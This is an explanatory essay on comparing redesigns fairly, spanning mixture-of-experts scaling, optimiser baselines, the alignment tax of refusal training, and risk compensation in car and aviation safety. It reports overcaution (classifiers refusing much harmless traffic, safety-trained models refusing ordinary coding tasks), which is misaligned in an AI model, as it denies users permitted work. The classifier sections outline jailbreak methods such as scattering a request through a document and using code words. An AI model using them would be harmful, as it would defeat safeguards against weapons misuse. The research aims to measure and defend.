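Tian and colleagues tuned dense models and mixtures separately, but they chose the details of the mixture mostly by varying one at a time. They acknowledge that this can miss interactions between them, and they found one such interaction themselves. Larger experts work better when the router spreads tokens unevenly.

In *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) make the broader criticism that most studies of mixtures vary the experts but keep the rest of the model fixed, such as its depth, its width and the layers that relate tokens to one another. Their examples include the work by Clark, Krajewski and Ludziejewski. If the best shape for the rest of the model depends on the experts, these studies may have tested experts in models that were the wrong shape for them.

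Wan and colleagues trained more than 670 mixtures with budgets from $10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations. They specify the size of each one by its computation per token, active parameters and total parameters. In a dense model these mostly rise together, but in a mixture they may not. Three of their mixtures had almost the same computation per token, yet their total parameters ranged from 5.3 to 10 billion.

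Nobody can re-optimise everything at once. The researchers counted 16 variables, and trying six values of each in every combination would take nearly 3 trillion training runs. They derived some variables from others and fixed several more, leaving four to vary.

They tested whether they could fix one of those four, the width of the model, while comparing the others. They trained ten designs at the smallest budget, each at many widths, for a total of 144 runs. Ranking the designs at a medium width gave almost the same order as ranking each at its own best width, with a rank correlation of 0.98. This is good evidence that fixing the width did not distort their comparisons, at least in small models.

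The researchers' other fixed choices are less well supported. Every mixture in the main study had 288 experts, with eight active for each token. They based these numbers on earlier work, including some of the studies they criticise for holding everything else fixed.

They also found that the range of designs with a nearly optimal loss widens as the budget grows. If that continues beyond their largest budget, $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, freezing the rest of the architecture would distort comparisons of large models less than comparisons of small ones. They compared mixtures only with each other, so the study can't show how much improving the rest of the architecture would increase the mixtures' advantage over dense models.

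### Optimisers and weak baselines

An *optimiser* is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters during training. AdamW has been the usual choice for language models. Many papers have proposed replacements and reported that these train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that much of this gain came from badly tuned baselines. Several of the papers had run AdamW with settings from the published recipe for OpenAI's GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimiser that was twice as fast as AdamW with the original recipe might therefore be no faster than AdamW with a better learning rate.

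The researchers compared eleven optimisers, including AdamW, and tuned all of them by the same method. They started from settings like those in the paper that introduced each optimiser, then tried a range of values for one setting while holding the others fixed. They kept a new value if it reduced the loss by more than 0.003, moved on to the next setting, and repeated this until no single change helped. In one example, doubling AdamW's warm-up period and halving the batch size reduced the loss from 3.298 to 3.263.

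Repeating this in full for larger models would have taken too much computation, so the researchers worked out which settings needed to change with model size or training length and retuned only those. For models of 1.2 billion parameters, they predicted the best settings from the smaller models. They checked the prediction for AdamW with a full search at one training length, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

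The speed-up is the number of tokens that AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number that the other optimiser needs.

| Model size (parameters) | Highest speed-ups over tuned AdamW |
|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | up to 1.4 times |
| 0.3–0.5 billion | about 1.3 times |
| 1.2 billion | about 1.1 times |

So the gain was real, but it was much smaller than most papers had claimed, and it shrank as the models grew. In the largest models it made no difference to benchmark results. After 193 billion tokens, the model trained with AdamW averaged 67.2 across ten benchmarks, and the one trained with Muon, a leading alternative, averaged 67.0.

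Even the factor of 1.1 may overstate the time saved, because the fastest optimisers, including Muon, do more calculation at each step. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a good implementation can keep this overhead below 10%, but an overhead close to 10% would cancel nearly all of the saving.

Giving every optimiser the same settings can still make a comparison unfair. One such setting is *weight decay*, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. AdamW worked best with a weight decay of about 0.1, while a similar optimiser called Lion needed about 0.6, so a test that used 0.1 for both would favour AdamW.

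The ranking also depended on how long training lasted. Muon was the best choice at up to four times the number of tokens that the Chinchilla rule recommends, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. Results from partway through a run could also mislead, because the learning rate is usually lowered towards the end of training, and the loss curves of different optimisers can cross as it falls. Wen and colleagues recommend comparing only finished models.

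Tuning the baseline can fail for less obvious reasons. Sophia's developers tuned the learning rate of AdamW, the baseline for their new optimiser. But according to Wen and colleagues, the developers' software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would otherwise have been. With properly shuffled text, Sophia had no significant advantage in models below half a billion parameters.

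Semenov and colleagues ran a similar study at about the same time and ranked two other optimisers, Mars and AdEMAMix, above Muon. Wen's group attributes this mainly to batch size. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of at most 0.1 million tokens, while Wen's used at least 0.4 million. Small batches make updates noisier, and Mars and AdEMAMix are designed to average out noise. Large batches make better use of many chips working in parallel, so each group may have found the right optimiser for its own hardware.

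Wen's tuning method stops when no single change helps, so it can miss two changes that help only when made together. This could have happened with any of the eleven optimisers, and it may have affected some more than others.

The trend with size is also uncertain beyond 1.2 billion parameters. A law fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Yet the developers of Kimi K2, a much larger model, chose a variant of Muon. Their choice is a reason not to rely heavily on the prediction, though it doesn't prove that Muon was faster.

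### One model with two harnesses

A trained model's test score depends partly on the *harness*, the software that feeds it tasks, manages its memory and runs its tools. For example, a model might solve 60% of a set of puzzles with a standard harness that every model uses, but 95% with its developer's own harness, which keeps a better record of the model's earlier steps.

The 60% shows how the model compares with other companies' models on the same software. The 95% shows what it can do with software designed for it, which is more useful to a customer who will run it that way.

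Comparing the 95% with a rival's score on the standard harness would be a mistake, because only one of the two designs would have been re-optimised, like putting wider rotors on just one drone. The 35-point difference comes from the software around the model, and a rival might gain as much from its own software.

But models may rank differently on the standard harness than they would at their best, because a shared harness can suit one model better than another. Ranking them at their best would require each company to supply its own harness, under common rules that limit the cost of each attempt and what the harness may contain. If the rules didn't limit the contents, a company could build knowledge of the puzzles into its harness, and the score would partly measure its engineers' skill at solving them.

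### Price per token and price per completed task

Companies usually charge for language models by the token, so buyers often compare prices per million tokens. This is reasonable if the models use about the same number of tokens and succeed equally often, as they might when sorting short emails. On harder tasks, one model may write far more than another before it finishes, or fail more often. Companies also split text into tokens differently, so a million tokens doesn't always cover the same amount of text.

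Suppose a buyer can tell for free whether an attempt has worked, and can retry a failed task with the same chance of success. If $p$ is the price per token, $n$ the number of tokens per attempt and $s$ the chance of success, the average cost of a completed task is

$$\frac{p\,n}{s}$$

Take two imaginary models, one of which charges five times as much per token as the other.

| | Model A | Model B |
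|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $2 | $10 |
| Tokens per attempt | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| Chance of success | 50% | 90% |
| Cost per attempt | $0.20 | $0.30 |
| Cost per completed task | $0.40 | $0.33 |

Model A is cheaper per token and per attempt, but Model B is cheaper per completed task. This ranking can reverse again if the buyer can change the settings. Many models let users limit how much the model writes before answering. If Model A used 50,000 tokens and still succeeded 45% of the time, its cost per completed task would fall to $0.22. A fair comparison would also tune Model B. If it used 20,000 tokens and succeeded 85% of the time, it would cost $0.24 per completed task, so Model A would be slightly cheaper.

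Neither figure includes the cost of checking the work. If checking each attempt takes a dollar's worth of a person's time, Model A costs $2.40 per completed task on its original settings and Model B costs $1.44. Shortening Model A's attempts no longer saves money, because the extra failures cost more to check than the buyer saves on tokens.

The formula also fails if retries don't help. Model A might succeed on the easier half of the tasks every time and never on the harder half. The buyer would then pay $0.20 for each easy task but could not use Model A for the hard ones at any price. Using Model A for the easy tasks and Model B for the rest might be cheaper than using either alone, if the buyer can tell the tasks apart in advance.

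## Measuring what an AI safety measure costs

To find out what a safety measure costs, AI researchers usually take a trained model, apply the measure, keep the rest of the recipe and record how far the model's test scores fall. They call the loss the *alignment tax*, or the *safety tax* when the measure trains a model to refuse harmful requests. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it for models that reason at length before answering:

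$$\Delta = J(\theta) - J(\theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the model before safety training, $\theta$ is the same model afterwards, and $J$ is its score on reasoning tests. If $\Delta$ is negative, its size is the tax.

The subtraction measures the effect of one training recipe on one model. It doesn't measure how much loss safety requires, because another recipe might make the model equally safe with a smaller loss. Researchers sometimes confuse the two. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, but no test of a single recipe can establish that the loss is inevitable.

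### InstructGPT's lost benchmark scores

According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Askell and colleagues first studied the alignment tax in 2021. A year later, OpenAI measured an alignment tax and then removed much of it by changing its training method.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT, as they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's outputs. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings, then used reinforcement learning to make GPT-3 produce outputs that the second model scored highly.

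After this training, the model did worse than GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), a common-sense test (HellaSwag), and French-to-English translation. The researchers then mixed in some updates that trained the model on ordinary pretraining text, as in GPT-3's original training. This greatly reduced the declines, and the contractors liked the outputs as much as before. Much of the decline had therefore come from leaving out pretraining text, which was avoidable.

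The size of the tax also depended on the test. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the same-sized GPT-3 about 85% of the time. The training that lowered the reading scores therefore made the model more useful to customers. Ouyang and colleagues note that public test sets don't reflect how people use their models.

OpenAI wrote that reducing the tax matters because developers are less likely to adopt an alignment technique that makes models worse at tasks people care about.

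### Ten minutes of refusal training

Huang, Hu and colleagues measured a much larger loss in reasoning models in *Safety Tax* (2025). They started with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training an ordinary language model, Qwen-32B-instruct, on worked solutions to hard problems. They then trained all its parameters on 1,000 safety examples, making five passes through the set.

The researchers tried two sets of examples. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful request with one fixed, short thought and a refusal. SafeChain's examples contain long reasoning before the response. To measure safety, they gave each model 1,000 new harmful prompts and used another model to judge how many answers were harmful. The reasoning score is the average of two mathematics tests and a science test.

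| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered the model's reasoning score by 31 points, leaving it lower than before the model was trained to reason. On a 30-question mathematics competition, the model's correct answers fell from 12 to 4. SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by only 7 points, but the model still answered nearly a third of the harmful prompts.

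The tax on this model was therefore 7 or 31 points, depending on which data the researchers used. The DirectRefusal run took ten minutes on eight chips, so it was a convenient experiment but a limited attempt to find the best safe model. Huang and colleagues limit their conclusion to a "sequential" pipeline, in which developers train a model to reason and then train it to be safe.

Their results for another model, LIMO32B, show that a safety measure can reduce capability without making a model safer. SafeChain lowered the model's science score from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its share of harmful answers stayed about the same (29.5% before, 30.5% after).

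### Safety training that changes less of the model

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) kept the DirectRefusal data but changed the training method. They suspected that updating every parameter altered far more of the model than refusals require. Earlier work suggested that safety behaviour depends on only a few directions in a model's parameters or internal signals, but full training changed most layers in the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions.

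They used *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and adds a small correction. A layer's parameters form a grid of numbers, $W$, and LoRA replaces it with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ is a grid with $r$ columns, $A$ is a grid with $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. With $r = 1$, the correction is just one column multiplied by one row. For a grid of 5,000 by 5,000, training then sets 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

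Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters using both LoRA and full training. They tested each model after every pass through the data, on 310 harmful requests and on problems in mathematics, science and programming. LoRA made the models about as safe as full training did and kept their reasoning close to its original level. The 14-billion model did slightly worse on programming and the 8-billion model on competition mathematics, while the 7-billion model sometimes improved.

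The comparison wasn't entirely fair to full training. The researchers tried LoRA with different values of $r$ and different layers, but for full training they varied only its length. Both methods used the learning rate from Huang's study, and a lower one might have reduced the damage from full training. This matters to someone choosing between the two methods, just as the weak AdamW baselines mattered to people choosing an optimiser. It has little bearing on whether refusal training must cause a large loss of reasoning, because one recipe that avoids the loss shows that it needn't.

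LoRA doesn't always avoid this problem. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman used it to train a small model that follows instructions but has no special training in reasoning, the trade-off between safety and usefulness was poor. They had predicted this from a simplified mathematical model, in which the damage to an old skill grows with the amount by which the rank $r$ exceeds what the new task needs, and shrinks with the number of directions over which the old skill is spread. They argue that reasoning is spread over many directions and following instructions over fewer. The experiment fits that theory, but the small model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so its size could also explain the result.

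Their safety test did not include *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, so the result applies only to plain harmful requests.

### When a refusal counts as a wrong answer

The software that runs a test can also change the measured tax. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that a common programming test started each model's answer with a sentence announcing a Python script. This led fully trained models to write code when they would otherwise often have refused, and it made reasoning models skip their reasoning. The researchers removed the sentence and suspect it explains why an earlier study by SafeChain's developers found unusually high programming scores after safety training and unusually low ones before it.

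Some of the "lost reasoning" in these studies may therefore be unnecessary refusals. A model that refuses to write a sorting program gets no marks, even if it could write one. A refusal is as useless to the user as a wrong answer, but a developer would fix it differently. DirectRefusal contains only harmful requests paired with refusals, so it gives the model no examples of questions it should answer. Adding some might recover part of the lost score. To find out how much, researchers would have to report refusals and wrong answers separately.

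### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Most safety measures have a setting that controls how strict they are, such as the length of training or the score at which a filter blocks a request. Each value of that setting gives one level of safety and one level of usefulness. Plotting these pairs gives a *trade-off curve*, which is much more informative about the measure than any single point.

Suppose a team is choosing between two filters and measures both at three settings.

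| Harmless requests refused | Attacks blocked by old filter | Attacks blocked by new filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 86% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 93% |
| 2% | 96% | 98% |

The new filter blocks more attacks than the old one at every refusal rate in the table. But if the team already runs the old filter at a 2% refusal rate and tests the new one only at 0.1%, the new filter blocks 86% of attacks and the old one 96%. The team may then wrongly conclude that the new filter is more convenient but less safe.

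The team can compare the filters at equal usefulness by fixing the share of harmless requests refused, as in each row. Or it can compare them at equal safety by measuring how many harmless requests each filter refuses when it blocks, say, 90% of attacks. Both methods favour the new filter here. But if the new filter blocked only 95% of attacks at the 2% setting, the curves would cross, and the team would have to decide how many refusals it can accept before judging which filter is better.

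Huang's results for s1.1-32B have the same problem, because DirectRefusal gave a safer model and SafeChain a better reasoner. A developer could match SafeChain's safety by sending each question at random to either the original model or the DirectRefusal version. With about half the questions going to each, 31% of the answers to harmful prompts would be harmful, as with SafeChain, but the reasoning score would be about 48%, compared with SafeChain's 56%. That eight-point advantage is some evidence for SafeChain. But DirectRefusal might have done as well if Huang's group had stopped training it after one or two passes. Testing after every pass, as Xue and Mirzasoleiman did, would show whether it does.

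The curve also depends on which variables the person drawing it can change. Tom Cunningham's *Thinking About Tradeoffs?* (2023) describes the levels of decision in a technology company, from choosing which items to show a user up to deciding how many people work on each product. Each lower level holds more variables fixed, so he expects a narrower range of achievable outcomes there, which he connects with the Le Chatelier principle.

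An AI company has similar levels. An operator may be able to change only a filter's threshold, while an engineering team can also retrain the filter, and the company can choose different pretraining data. With the same budget, the team can do anything the operator could, so its best tradeoff curve between safety and capability is at least as good at every point. The capability loss the operator measures is therefore an upper limit on the loss needed to reach that degree of safety, provided the original model was already as capable as the budget allowed.

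### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic's filters for its Claude models show how far the cost of a safety measure can fall as engineers redesign it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which extract detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. The work focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One filter read the user's input and another the model's output. The researchers wrote rules describing allowed and forbidden content, had a language model generate examples from them, and trained the filters on those examples.

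They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so anyone who judged the protection by this prototype would have concluded that it makes the product unusable.

The researchers then described more kinds of harmless content in the rules, reset the thresholds, varied the training data more and built the filters from a smaller model. Applied to the same field, the new version refused about 1.74% of traffic and let fewer attacks through. Those attacks were replays of ones people had written against the prototype. Nobody had tried to break the new version specifically, so it may be weaker than this result suggests.

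Another version of the filters covered only chemical weapons. The researchers chose thresholds that caught as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping wrongful refusals below fixed limits on public collections of prompts. The filters cut the success rate of test attacks from 86% to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, they increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

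### The redesigned classifiers

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two ways around the earlier design. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through a long document and ask the model to reassemble it. The attacker could also have the model use code words, so that its output looked harmless to a filter that hadn't seen the input.

The researchers replaced the two filters with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the output together with the input. This made the system harder to attack but increased the compute used for filtering by half. They then added a first classifier that used less compute. It checked all traffic and passed only about 10% to the exchange classifier.

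In the final version, a *linear probe* does the first check. It takes a weighted sum of signals that Claude already computes internally, so the check adds almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the external classifier.

| System | Computing cost of filters (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
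| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A company with no computing power to spare would have rejected the exchange classifier after testing it alone. The extra computing power it needed depended on running it on every conversation, and the later designs don't do that.

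Some of the reported improvements need a different baseline. Cunningham and colleagues say their final system reduces compute by a factor of 40, but this is relative to the exchange classifier. Relative to the 2025 design, the factor is about 29. Even that may overstate the advantage, because newer underlying models and better software account for a threefold reduction on their own. If the 2025 design could get the same reduction from them, the final system's advantage would be about tenfold.

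The researchers also compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 study, but those figures come from filters that applied different rules and guarded different models on different traffic. The rebuilt 2025 design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the new design reduced refusals by about a third relative to it.

The table shows that the final system costs far less than the two-classifier system, but not that it is safer. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the rebuilt 2025 design, 5 in the two-classifier system and 1 in the final system, but they made only 198,000 attempts on the final system. If it were as weak as the two-classifier system, that many attempts would uncover 1.7 serious weaknesses on average, and one or none about half the time. The researchers also changed the guarded model, the questions and the payments between rounds, which makes the results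 harder to compare.

Systems that are equally useful on one set of conversations can also differ on another. Cunningham and colleagues set the rebuilt 2025 design and the exchange classifier to refuse the same share, 0.1%, of WildChat, a public collection of conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the 2025 design refused nearly twice as much as the exchange classifier. A developer who wants the systems to refuse customers equally often should set the thresholds on conversations like those customers have.

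### Choosing a second filter

A filter that works well alone may add little to a system that already has another filter. Suppose a developer uses filter A and can add either B or C. A harmful request gets through only if A and the added filter both miss it. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, A misses 100, B misses 200 and C misses 120. C is better than B when the developer tests each one alone.

B's misses are independent of A's, so B misses 20% of the 100 requests that A misses, and 20 get through. C's 120 misses include all 100 of A's, so all 100 still get through.

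| Filters | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|
| A | 10% |
| B | 20% |
| C | 12% |
| A and B | 2% |
| A and C | 10% |

In general,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{A misses}) \times P(\text{second filter misses, given that A misses})$$

The last factor is 20% for B and 100% for C. The developer can measure it directly by testing each candidate only on the requests that A lets through.

Adding C would be worse than doing nothing, because it would refuse some harmless requests without stopping any more harmful ones. B would also refuse some harmless requests, so a developer who limits refusals may have to relax both A and B. Suppose A then misses 15% of harmful requests and B misses 30%, still independently. Together they would miss 4.5%, which is less than half of what A misses alone.

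Cunningham and colleagues found a real case of this. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from jailbreak attempts, they averaged the scores of two classifiers and blocked an exchange if the average was too high. Combining the probe with an external classifier worked much better than combining two external classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less closely with the external classifier's, probably because the probe reads Claude's internal signals while the external classifiers read only text.

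The order in which researchers add filters also affects how much credit each one gets. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of attacks on a model with ordinary safety training, 14% succeeded. Adding an input filter reduced this to 2%, and then adding an output filter reduced it to 0.5%. In this order, the input filter gets credit for a drop of 12 percentage points and the output filter for only 1.5, even though the output filter stopped three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If the researchers had added the output filter first, it might have received most of the credit.

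Independence on recorded attacks may not last either, because attackers will look for requests that get past both filters.

### Removing dangerous text before training

All these measures start with a finished model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead changed the text from which a model learns. They wanted to protect *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. Filters around such a model are little use, because whoever downloads it can remove them. The researchers say that users can also undo existing safety training within a few hundred steps of further training.

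The researchers made a list of terms from papers on potentially dangerous biology and flagged documents that contained at least two of them. Their strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the pretraining set. A milder version used a small language model to check flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

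The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. Every model received 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models trained on some documents more than once. This comparison uses equal training length and almost equal computation, which suits a developer with a fixed computing budget.

Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous topics, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The effect of filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after pretraining withstood.

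A researcher who tested safety measures only on finished models could not have found this option. Still, removing knowledge provides only one kind of safety, because a filtered model can use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt, for example from a web search. The researchers found that *circuit breaking*, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful topics, helps with this. None of their defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

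"No loss of unrelated abilities" also does not rule out a loss of related ones. The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little, so a filtered model may be less useful to someone studying vaccines. Their models were small and not meant to compete with the best of their size, so a large model might show losses that these did not. Ouyang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which filtering pretraining text made models slightly worse at predicting language.

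### Losses that remain after redesign

These results don't show that every alignment tax can fall to zero. Mixing in pretraining text greatly reduced InstructGPT's losses but did not eliminate them, and LoRA left small drops in some tests. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* concludes that other methods, including merging models, reduce the tax but that "a slight drawback still exists".

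Some conflicts between safety and helpfulness come from the requests themselves. Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical-weapons filters increased refusals more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. If a student and a poisoner type the same question, a model that receives only the text must either help both or refuse both. A better filter can reduce mistakes about questions that differ, but to separate identical ones the developer would need other information, such as who is asking.

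Here the trade-off is real, and its size depends on how many people ask for legitimate reasons and how much harm an answer could do. Redesign is more promising when the skill people want is unrelated to the danger. For example, there is no obvious reason why training a model to refuse to explain nerve agents should make it worse at geometry.

Redesign also takes time and money. Suppose a company has to release a reasoning model in a week, and the only recipe its engineers know for making the model safer lowers its reasoning score by 10 points. They might find a better recipe in three months, but that doesn't help customers who use the model until then. The 10-point loss is the correct figure for this release, and the company has to decide whether to accept it for the added safety or delay.

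Some redesigns are harder to fit within the deadline than others. Filtering the pretraining text adds less than 1% to the cost of training if the company does it beforehand, but for a finished model it means repeating the whole training run. LoRA needs no new data and takes less computation than full training, so the engineers could try it within the week. They could also save a copy of the model after each pass and choose the one with the best balance of safety and reasoning.

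A government writing a rule for models that companies will train in two years has more variables to consider, as it did with high-octane petrol. Developers will have time to redesign their training around the rule, so a 10-point loss measured this week may no longer apply, though they may not eliminate it entirely. The classifiers' overhead fell sharply within a year, but that was one company working on one kind of filter, with a commercial reason to reduce the overhead.

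## Allowing for what people do once a safety measure is in place

A filter that blocks 95% of recorded attacks prevents 95% of the harm only if people keep using the model as before. They may instead trust the model with riskier work, use it more often or switch to a product without the filter. The designer can't set their behaviour, but it can change when the design does.

Re-optimising a drone can't make it worse by the engineer's own measure. But drivers, customers and rival companies adjust to suit themselves, and their adjustments can cancel the benefit of a safety measure or even do more harm than the measure prevents.

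### Adding up the harm

Let $h$ be the harm per use of a product and $n$ the number of uses. Let $h_s$ and $n_s$ be the same quantities for whatever people switch to. The total harm is

$$H = hn + h_s n_s$$

Suppose a workshop machine injures 10 people per million uses, and people use it 100 million times a year. A new guard halves the injury rate for anyone who takes as much care as before.

| What people do | Injuries per year |
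|---|---|
| Use the machine without the guard | 1,000 |
| Use the guard and behave as before | 500 |
| Take less care, so that the rate falls only to 8 per million | 800 |
| Use the machine 50% more | 750 |
| Move 20% of uses to a cheaper machine that injures 40 per million | 1,200 |

In the last row, the guard has raised the machine's price, so some users have switched to a more dangerous machine. The guard prevents 5 injuries per million uses, but every million uses that move to the other machine add 35. Total injuries rise once more than about 14% (5/35) of uses move. If the guard prevented only 1 injury per million uses, the threshold would be about 3%, so a small change in what people do can cancel a measure's direct benefit when that benefit is small.

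Users may still gain from a measure that doesn't reduce injuries. Someone who works faster because a guard protects them saves time, and could have kept working slowly if they preferred the extra safety. If they judge the risk correctly and nobody else can get hurt, the guard hasn't made them worse off. But drivers who speed up put pedestrians at greater risk without benefiting them.

### Car safety rules

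Researchers call it *risk compensation* when people take more risks because something protects them. The best-known claim about it concerns American cars. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the safety features that the federal government required in the mid to late 1960s were seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel.

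The economist Sam Peltzman looked for the effect of these rules in national trends in road deaths, allowing for economic and other variables. The result he stated most confidently, in an article quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". He thought the rules saved some people inside cars, but that drivers took more risks and killed more people outside them. In his monograph from the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) made the milder claim that the evidence was broadly consistent with "some increase" in risk-taking.

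National trends are a weak test because many other things affect road deaths, including drinking, road building and the number of young drivers. Adjusting incorrectly for any of these could hide the effect of the rules.

Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. After controlling for vehicle type and age, he found that the federal standards were associated with substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile, and he estimated the total reduction at about 37,000 deaths. Because this method compares vehicles on the road in the same years, it depends much less on estimating national trends correctly.

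Robertson also found that the regulated vehicles had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists. This is strong evidence against Peltzman's explanation. A padded instrument panel doesn't protect pedestrians, so if it made drivers more reckless, they should have hit more pedestrians. But the dual brakes may have prevented some collisions, which would hide a small increase in recklessness. Deaths per mile also can't show whether people drove further because they felt safer.

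An earlier reply to Peltzman, *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977), cites a number of researchers who found that seat belts and other required features substantially reduced occupant deaths in crashes. But deaths per crash don't show whether drivers crash more often. If belts halved deaths per crash and drivers had 20% more crashes, occupant deaths would still fall by 40%, though people outside the car would face 20% more crashes. The pedestrian figures are therefore better evidence on compensation, although they cover all the required features together, and some drivers of cars with belts may not wear them.

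### Anti-lock brakes

An anti-lock braking system (ABS) stops the wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer while braking hard. It did well on test tracks, and an analysis of past crashes predicted that fitting it to every car in Germany would reduce severe crashes by 10–15%.

Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested the brakes in traffic with Munich taxi drivers. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes their hypothesis, which came from the theory of *risk homeostasis*. According to this theory, people accept a certain level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they return to it. Better brakes don't change that level, so they shouldn't reduce crashes in the long run.

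Drivers received taxis with or without ABS at random, so cautious drivers couldn't choose the safer cars. The two groups crashed at about the same overall rate but had different types of crashes. This is consistent with drivers fully offsetting the brakes' benefit by driving less carefully, but it doesn't prove that they did. The brakes may help less on ordinary roads than on test tracks, or drivers may use them badly. Taxi drivers also have an unusually strong reason to use better brakes to finish trips faster.

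A later American study had a similar result. According to Purdue News, Mannering and his colleagues followed the same drivers in Washington State for five years from 1992, as airbags and ABS became common. They concluded that drivers' responses were enough to cancel the "modest technological benefits" of both.

But drivers with ABS don't necessarily do more harm to others. *Positive Externalities from Active Car Safety Systems*, which uses a large set of German accident data, finds that ABS and electronic stability control reduce the damage in crashes that other drivers cause. This could be true even if cars with ABS crash as often as cars without it.

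The studies support some compensation for some measures, and possibly complete compensation for ABS, but not a general rule that drivers cancel every improvement. One plausible reason for the difference is that drivers can feel better brakes each time they use them but notice a padded panel only in a crash. Researchers had not settled this, though, and *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) says that knowledge of which features cause compensation is limited. Someone judging a new measure should therefore estimate how people will respond and check that estimate against total crashes and harm to people outside the vehicle.

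### Child seats on aircraft

In 2003, the US Federal Aviation Administration was planning to require children under two to fly in child seats instead of on a parent's lap. Families might then have to buy another ticket, and some would drive instead, which is usually more dangerous. Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, calculated how many families would have to switch to driving before the rule caused more deaths than it prevented.

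They began with 6.5 million flights a year by children under two and an average of 27.7 deaths per 100 million passenger flights. About 30% of deaths happened in crashes that somebody survived, and they assumed a child seat could help only in those. They also assumed that, in such a crash, a child in a child seat would have half the average passenger's risk, and a child on a lap 2.5 times the risk of a child in a child seat. On these figures, the rule would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year. The estimate ranged from 0.05 under less favourable assumptions to 1.6 under more favourable ones.

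The researchers assumed that each avoided flight would add 300 miles of driving by a family of three. They also assumed that parents of young children drive at 0.3 times the average risk, since few would be drunk or very young.

With these inputs, if every affected family drove, about 13 people a year would die on the roads and about 5 fewer would die on aircraft, a net increase of about 7.5 deaths. Dividing the 0.4 deaths that child seats would prevent by 7.5 gives the break-even share, 5.4% of families.

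| Assumption | Share of families who could switch before total deaths rise |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 5.4% |
| 200 extra miles of driving per flight | 13% |
| Families drive at a fifth of the average risk | 12% |
| Families drive at the average risk | 1% |

The researchers thought the break-even share was unlikely to exceed 15%. The rule's direct benefit is so small that this result holds even if road travel is not very dangerous.

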